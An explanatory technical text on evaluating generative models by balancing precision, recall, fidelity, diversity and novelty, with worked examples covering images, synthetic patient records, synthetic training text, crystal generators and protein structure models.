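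A weighted score lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. The $F_b$ score that Sajjadi and colleagues use to summarize precision-recall curves is a weighted harmonic mean of precision $p$ and recall $r$:

$$\frac{1}{F_b}=\frac{1}{1+b^2}\cdot\frac1p+\frac{b^2}{1+b^2}\cdot\frac1r$$

With $b=8$, recall has 64/65 of the weight. With $b=1/8$, precision has 64/65. For three models from the small world of A, B, C and D, the scores are:

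| Model | Precision | Recall | $F_{1/8}$ | $F_1$ | $F_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyist | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Flawed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The narrow model ranks above the flawed one when precision matters most and below it when recall does. Sajjadi and colleagues reject $F_1$ because it weights the two equally, so a model with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 would tie with one that has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. They report both $F_8$ and $F_{1/8}$, which lets readers decide whether precision or recall matters more. The copyist comes first in every column because none of these scores measures novelty.

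The type of average matters as well as the weights. Suppose three models have (precision, recall) scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.3, 0.9). An ordinary weighted average never ranks the balanced model first, whatever the weights, because one of the other two always scores at least 0.6. $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does rank it first, with 0.55 against 0.45 for the other two.

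A developer who doesn't yet know the weights can keep the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used this idea to compare versions of StyleGAN, the generator of faces. Training is noisy, and they saw FID change by up to 14 percent from one training iteration to the next, so researchers usually save many snapshots and keep the one with the best FID. With precision and recall there is no single best snapshot, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the frontier for each version:

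| Version | Change to the training recipe | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (includes a layer meant to increase variety) | Baseline |
| B | Remove that layer | More precision, less recall |
| C | Weaken a penalty on the second network by a factor of 100 | A larger shift toward precision |
| D | Train at full image size from the start | Worse on both |
| E | Shift the second network's input images at random | More precision, less recall |
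| F | Switch off one normalization step | More recall |

D is the only change that made both scores worse, so a developer could reject it without knowing what the faces were for. The choice among the others depends on the intended use. A and F, which had high recall, had better FID than B and C, and F set a record for this collection of faces. A team that tuned by FID alone would therefore have moved toward variety without deciding to. E was an exception, since it had somewhat lower recall but still improved FID slightly.

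A developer can also adjust the balance after training, with truncation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several truncation methods. The usual one, which pulls every latent vector toward the average, did well on precision and recall. It did much less well when they replaced recall with FID, because it crowds the outputs toward typical faces. The best method overall moved only the unlikely vectors, placing them at the edge of the region where vectors are common. Since one trained model can reach many combinations of precision and recall, a difference between two models tested at a single setting each may be due more to the settings than to the models.

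### Three uses for the same models

For a user who needs one convincing picture of any kind, the copyist and the narrow model never fail, while the flawed model fails half the time. Preference votes would rank the models the same way, because voters also judge single outputs. The gap is small in practice, since a user who can ask again has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one sound picture from the flawed model in five attempts. If the picture has to show a D, the narrow model is useless and the flawed model ranks second.

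A hospital that wants to release artificial records can't use the copyist, because it reproduces real patients' records. The flawed model is the better of the other two if the hospital can find and remove the broken records before release, because the remaining records represent all four kinds of patient. If it can't, the narrow model may be safer. Its records are accurate for patients of kind A, and the hospital can label them that way. Researchers who received the flawed model's records would have no real data to check them against.

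For broad exploration with a reliable checker, the flawed model is the best of the first three. Its 1,000 outputs include about 500 sound new items, spread over all four kinds. The narrow model produces 1,000 sound new items, but all are of kind A, and the copyist produces nothing new. The inventor would be better still because one in ten of its items is of an unknown fifth kind, even though its maximum precision is only 0.9.

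| Use | Order |
|---|---|
| One convincing picture of any kind | Copyist and narrow tie, then flawed |
| Release of private data, with broken records removed | Flawed, narrow; copyist excluded |
| Exploration with a reliable checker | Flawed, narrow, copyist |

### What filtering can repair

The flawed model does well in two of these uses because a filter can remove its mistakes, but filtering requires extra samples. If a share $p$ of the outputs is sound, getting $n$ sound items takes $n/p$ outputs on average. The flawed model therefore needs two outputs per sound item, and a model with a precision of 1 percent needs 100. This is easy when a program generates and checks the items, but very expensive when checking requires laboratory work.

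A filter can also correct proportions. The unbalanced model makes 70 percent A and 10 percent each of B, C and D. Keeping every B, C and D but only one A in seven leaves equal numbers of all four and discards 60 percent of the output. This corresponds to the point on the model's precision-recall curve with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1.

Filtering only removes outputs, so it cannot add a kind that the model never makes. A narrow model still produces only A after filtering. If a model makes D once in a million outputs, a filter will eventually find one, but retraining the model would be better. Low recall is therefore the harder fault to fix after training, which is a reason to weight recall heavily when outputs can be checked easily and reliably.

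The checker's errors matter more as sound items become rarer. Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of sound items and 5 percent of broken ones. If half the output is sound, 95 percent of the accepted items are sound. If only 1 percent of the output is sound, only 16 percent of the accepted items are. A checker that rejects unusual items along with broken ones would also reduce coverage, but someone who looked only at precision would see an improvement.

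### Text for training other models

Developers who generate text to train a language model need examples that are both correct and varied. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* measures the two separately, in a way that also gives a combined score. It starts from the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the embeddings of generated and reference text, which is the average distance that the generated items would have to move to reproduce the reference distribution. Let $N$ be the average distance from a generated item to its nearest reference item, and let $\kappa$ be the average distance between two random reference items. Then

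$$\text{fidelity}=e^{-N/\kappa},\qquad \text{diversity}=e^{-(W_1-N)/\kappa},\qquad \text{fidelity}\times\text{diversity}=e^{-W_1/\kappa}$$

$N$ measures how far the items must move for each to reach its nearest reference item. They usually have to move further to cover all the reference data in the right proportions, and the diversity score measures that extra distance.

In the earlier example, half the correct answers are 0 and half are 10, so $\kappa$ is 5 because two random answers are 10 apart half the time.

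| Outputs | Fidelity | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0, half 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half 1, half 9 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| All 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All 5 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Surprisingly, the model in the last row gets a perfect diversity score even though it always outputs 5. Its outputs are 5 away from the nearest reference item, and matching them to both 0 and 10 adds no distance. A high diversity score therefore means little when fidelity is low.

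On ordinary text, the scores separated fidelity from diversity fairly well. The researchers built ten collections of papers or Wikipedia articles, each with ten topics, and scored subsets covering one to ten of the topics. Diversity rose with the number of topics in every collection, while fidelity showed a statistically significant trend in only two.

They then tested whether diversity predicts how useful training data will be. They built seven datasets of about the same size from GSM8K, which has about 7,400 school mathematics problems for training. For each dataset, they took between 0.1 and 10 percent of these problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write variations, from 999 per seed in the narrowest dataset to 9 per seed in the broadest. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. For the reference, they used another artificial dataset with one variation of every original problem, because comparing with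 the human-written problems would have mixed differences in writing style with differences in the mathematics.

The small language model Llama-3.2-1B was trained on each of the seven datasets and then tested on GSM8K's test problems. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with the datasets' diversity and −0.670 with their fidelity, though the correlation with fidelity was not statistically significant. Training on the artificial reference dataset led to higher accuracy than training on the original problems, both for this model and for one with three billion parameters.

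The experiment is good evidence that variety in the seeds matters when the amount of text is fixed. It is weaker evidence for this particular score, because diversity and accuracy both rose with the number of seeds, and a simple count of the seeds might have predicted accuracy just as well. The datasets also had similar fidelity by design, so the result doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant. A dataset full of wrong solutions would presumably be harmful however varied it was. The advantage over the original problems may partly come from GPT-5.2's solutions, since the researchers had asked the model to show clear reasoning steps.

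### Patient records

Artificial patient records also serve as training data, but they have to protect the people in the original data. In the COVID-19 study by Alaa and colleagues, the choice of metric made the difference between an AUC of 0.79 and one of 0.55. The best of the four generators was ADS-GAN, which was designed to keep patients from being identifiable, followed by a Wasserstein GAN, a variational autoencoder and a plain GAN. The prediction program was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the ranking might have been different with a more flexible program.

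ADS-GAN has a setting $\lambda$ that controls how heavily its training objective weights privacy. When Alaa and colleagues raised $\lambda$, authenticity rose and precision fell. A data holder can plot precision against authenticity for different values of $\lambda$ and choose the most useful setting that still meets a minimum for privacy. The authenticity of held-out patients is the right benchmark for that minimum.

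Alaa and colleagues also used their measures to filter individual records. They discarded those that failed either the precision or the authenticity test and trained the prediction program on the rest. Its AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, a statistically significant gain that required no change to the generator. The gain was modest, and the AUC remained below the 0.79 that the program had reached with ADS-GAN's records in the comparison of generators.

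Because this kind of filtering tests for typical records, it tends to discard those of patients with rare conditions or unusual combinations of symptoms, and the AUC may not reveal the loss. The filtering might improve a program that predicts deaths in the general population, but a researcher studying a small group of patients would lose the records that mattered. Alaa and colleagues suggest that their measures could help check how well artificial data represent subgroups, but they leave this to later work. Someone planning to study a small group should calculate the scores for each subgroup before and after filtering.

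### New materials

Materials scientists usually require generated crystals to be stable, unique (no duplicates in the same set of outputs) and novel (no match in the training data). The review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes the standard measure, the SUN rate, which is the share of generated crystals that meet all three requirements.

To judge a crystal's stability, researchers estimate its energy and subtract the lowest energy that the same atoms could reach as a mixture of known crystals. The difference is called the energy above the hull. If it is zero or less, the crystal counts as stable because it could not lower its energy by breaking up into those known crystals. Many researchers also accept values up to 0.1 electronvolts per atom and call these crystals metastable.

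The share of samples that meet several criteria at once can't be calculated from the share that meets each one. Hagemann, Ueltzen and colleagues (2026) tested a generator guided by features of training crystals in *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation*. Of its outputs, 11.7 percent were stable and 51.2 percent were novel. If the two properties were independent, about 6 percent would be both, but only 0.8 percent were stable, unique and novel (SUN). Most of the stable crystals must have been either already known or duplicates of one another.

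In the same experiment, 7.7 percent of the outputs were stable and 61.0 percent were novel without the guidance. Which version scored higher depended on the stability threshold. The guided version had the higher SUN rate, 0.8 against 0.5 percent, but the unguided version led by 18.0 to 16.7 percent when metastable crystals also counted.

The number of crystals a laboratory plans to generate can reverse a ranking too. Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, fine-tuned a diffusion model called MiAD by rewarding it for stable crystals. Training maximized

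$$\mathbb E[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for crystal $x$, $\pi$ is the distribution of the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ that of the original. The weight $\beta$ determines how much the model has to gain in stability to justify moving away from its original variety. In the ideal solution, every crystal's original probability grows or shrinks in proportion to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. A crystal with a reward 0.1 higher than another's gains a factor of 1.2 over it at $\beta=0.5$, but a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A low $\beta$ therefore concentrates the output on a few crystals with high rewards.

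The table shows the SUN rates for different numbers of generated crystals. DPOK and RTB are fine-tuning methods, and Chemeleon2-GRPO is another generator fine-tuned with rewards.

| Model | 2,000 crystals | 10,000 crystals | 100,000 crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiAD, original | 12.65% | 11.08% | 9.36% |
| MiAD with DPOK, $\beta=0.01$ | 21.50% | 11.47% | 3.19% |
| MiAD with RTB, $\beta=0.5$ | 17.15% | 15.55% | 10.32% |
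| Chemeleon2-GRPO | 19.05% | 15.05% | 7.70% |

The version with $\beta=0.01$ is the best of the four at 2,000 crystals and by far the worst at 100,000, where it yields 3,190 new stable crystals compared with 9,360 from the original MiAD. It keeps producing stable crystals, but more and more of them are repeats. Nazarov and colleagues consider the results for larger samples more meaningful, because a materials search needs a steady supply of distinct candidates. A laboratory that could follow up only a few hundred crystals might reasonably prefer the $\beta=0.01$ version.

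The comparison with Chemeleon2-GRPO is somewhat uncertain because the same neural network, CHGNet, supplied the energies for both MiAD's rewards and the final test, which may favor the fine-tuned versions of MiAD. But the fall in Chemeleon2-GRPO's rate, from 19.05 to 7.70 percent, doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Weak points of the SUN rate

SUN rates from different studies are rarely comparable. Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-GenBench*, point out that researchers use different energy sources, reference collections and rules for matching crystals. Some calculate novelty over all outputs and others only over the stable ones. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026) makes a similar point and recommends publishing the separate rates along with the joint one.

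The choice of reference collection has a particularly large effect. A crystal that is missing from a small training set may be well known elsewhere. *CrystalReasoner* (2026) first checked for novelty against the 24,231 crystals in its training data. When it used a much larger collection, the counts being compared fell to 17, 9 and 2 crystals, too few to rank the models. Betala and colleagues use a collection of about 5 million structures to test both novelty and stability. A larger collection also makes the stability test stricter, because it contains more competing materials that a crystal could break up into.

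Even a crystal that passes this stricter test may be a minor variation on a known one. Hagemann and colleagues cite Negishi and colleagues, who found that most of the valid and metastable crystals from current generators were duplicates of training crystals or could be produced by substituting chemically similar elements. Chemists can make such substitutions without a generative model.

The stability test is approximate. Neural networks that estimate energies are much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations but inherit biases from their training data, so Betala and colleagues average the results of three. They also warn that a crystal with a low energy above the hull can still be unstable, because a slight displacement of its atoms might lower its energy further. *DynaCrys* (2026) reports SUN rates at both common thresholds and checks 2,000 of each model's unique and novel candidates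 with quantum-mechanical calculations.

Trade-offs remain even with better checks. Betala and colleagues compared 12 generators and found that those with more stable output tended to have less novelty and diversity, and that none was best on every measure.

A more basic weakness is that the SUN rate scores crystals one at a time. The narrow model would have a perfect rate as long as it kept producing new crystals of kind A. Hagemann and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with real crystals. A continuous version of the SUN rate was nearly the same for a fair sample of held-out crystals and a sample that contained only structures with fewer than ten atoms. It also hardly changed when they removed every crystal that contained oxygen.

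### Transport Novelty Distance

To include the whole distribution, Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, compare all the generated crystals with the training set at once. A network converts each crystal into 32 numbers. An algorithm then pairs generated crystals with training crystals so that the total distance is as small as possible. Finally, each pair at distance $d$ receives a penalty:

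$$\omega(d)=\begin{cases}M(\tau-d) & \text{if } d<\tau\\ d-\tau & \text{if } d\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Pairs closer than the threshold $\tau$ are penalized as memorized, and pairs farther apart are penalized for low quality. The weight $M$ compensates for the rarity of close pairs. To set it, the researchers split the training data in half, pair the halves and divide the number of pairs farther apart than $\tau$ by the number of closer ones. If a tenth of the pairs are closer, $M$ is 9. With $\tau=1$, an exact copy would then have a penalty of 9, a crystal at distance 1 a penalty of 0 and a crystal at distance 3 a penalty of 2.

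The copyist scores badly because every pair has a distance of zero. The narrow model scores badly because the pairing uses every training crystal, so many of its outputs are paired with distant crystals. The flawed model scores badly because its broken crystals are far from every training crystal. In a test with real data, the score rose almost linearly as training crystals replaced held-out ones.

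When Hagemann and colleagues scored 10,000 crystals from each of six generators, ADiT scored highest, followed by the held-out real crystals, with MatterGen just below them. ADiT's lead over real crystals is a warning sign, and the researchers suspect that the model produces near-copies of training crystals that are just different enough to avoid a large penalty. They also note that the score doesn't measure stability directly and is unsuitable as a training objective. Outputs score best at exactly distance $\tau$ from the training crystals, so a generator could learn to produce crystals at that distance whether or not they were good materials.

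Using one distance to measure both quality and memorization creates another problem. As outputs move closer to the training data, the quality score improves but the memorization penalty grows, so the measure can't reward a crystal for being both physically sensible and structurally new. The 2026 paper by Hagemann and colleagues therefore uses two networks. One is good at recognizing whether two crystals are the same, and its distances determine the memorization penalty. The other estimates energies, and its internal features determine the penalty for poor quality. Outputs between the two thresholds receive no penalty.

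This newer transport score got worse for the samples without large crystals or without oxygen, as it should. It also ranked the generator Chemeleon2 worst, while the continuous SUN score ranked it best. Chemeleon2 was trained with rewards to produce crystals that are rare in the training data. The transport score gives the better warning for someone who wants a model of known chemistry. But its low ranking would be a poor reason to reject Chemeleon2 in a search for unusual materials, where a departure from the training distribution could be exactly what the user wants.

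The researchers also found that relaxing the generated crystals, which lets the atoms settle into lower-energy positions, usually improved quality but increased memorization. Some apparently new crystals were known ones with their atoms slightly out of place, so novelty tests should come after relaxation.

### Proteins

Quality and diversity don't always conflict. In *MGPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to generate a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. During training, a program altered some of the model's structures, and the model learned from the scores of both the original and altered versions. The final model produced eight structures for each test protein. The TM-score measures how closely two structures match, from 0 to 1. Quality is the average TM-score against the protein's known structure, and diversity is the average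 of 1 minus the TM-score between pairs of the eight. A protein counts as collapsed if another measure of diversity, based on the model's internal code for structures, fell by more than half during this training.

| Training method | Quality | Diversity | Collapsed proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with rewards | 0.706 | 0.128 | – |
| Rewards, no altered variants | 0.741 | 0.131 | 20.4% |
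| Altered variants, one common average | 0.726 | 0.118 | 27.8% |
| Altered variants, separate averages (MGPO) | 0.753 | 0.152 | 5.8% |

The two methods in the last rows differ mainly in what they compare each variant with. One uses the average of all variants, which makes the model less likely to explore a promising family of structures that starts with low scores. The other, MGPO, uses variants of similar shape, so the model can still learn from improvements within such a family. MGPO has the best quality and the best diversity in the table, so a developer could choose it without deciding how to weigh one against the other.

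Whether the extra diversity is useful depends on the protein. Zhang and colleagues motivate their method by noting that one sequence can have several valid structures, but their test compares every output with a single known structure. If a protein had only one structure, a perfect model would have a quality of 1 and a diversity of 0. To show that the diversity is useful, researchers would need to test the model on proteins with several confirmed structures and count how many of those structures it produces.

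### One score or several

The best argument for combining criteria is that a single output often has to meet all of them. A stable but known crystal and a new but unstable one are both useless to someone looking for new materials, however many of each a model generates. The SUN rate directly counts the crystals that are stable, unique and novel. Separate averages can't replace it, as the gap between 6 percent and 0.8 percent showed. A combined score also settles conflicts between separate scores, which is one reason Hagemann and colleagues give for developing Transport Novelty Distance.

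The case against a combined score is strongest for properties of a whole set of samples. In the example with 0 and 10, a model that always answers 0 and one that always answers 5 both have a combined score of 0.37, which hides that the first needs more variety and the second needs better answers. The weights also depend on someone's judgment about a particular use, so a hospital and a materials laboratory have no reason to share them.

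Some combined scores avoid part of this problem because they can be separated exactly into their components. The text score is the product of fidelity and diversity, and Transport Novelty Distance is the sum of penalties for memorization and poor quality. Reporting the components takes no extra work and lets readers apply their own weights.

It also helps to fix the weights and thresholds before comparing any models, because anyone who chooses the weight after seeing the results can choose which model wins. In the small world, the narrow model has a higher $F_b$ than the flawed one when recall has less than a quarter of the weight, and a lower $F_b$ when recall has more.
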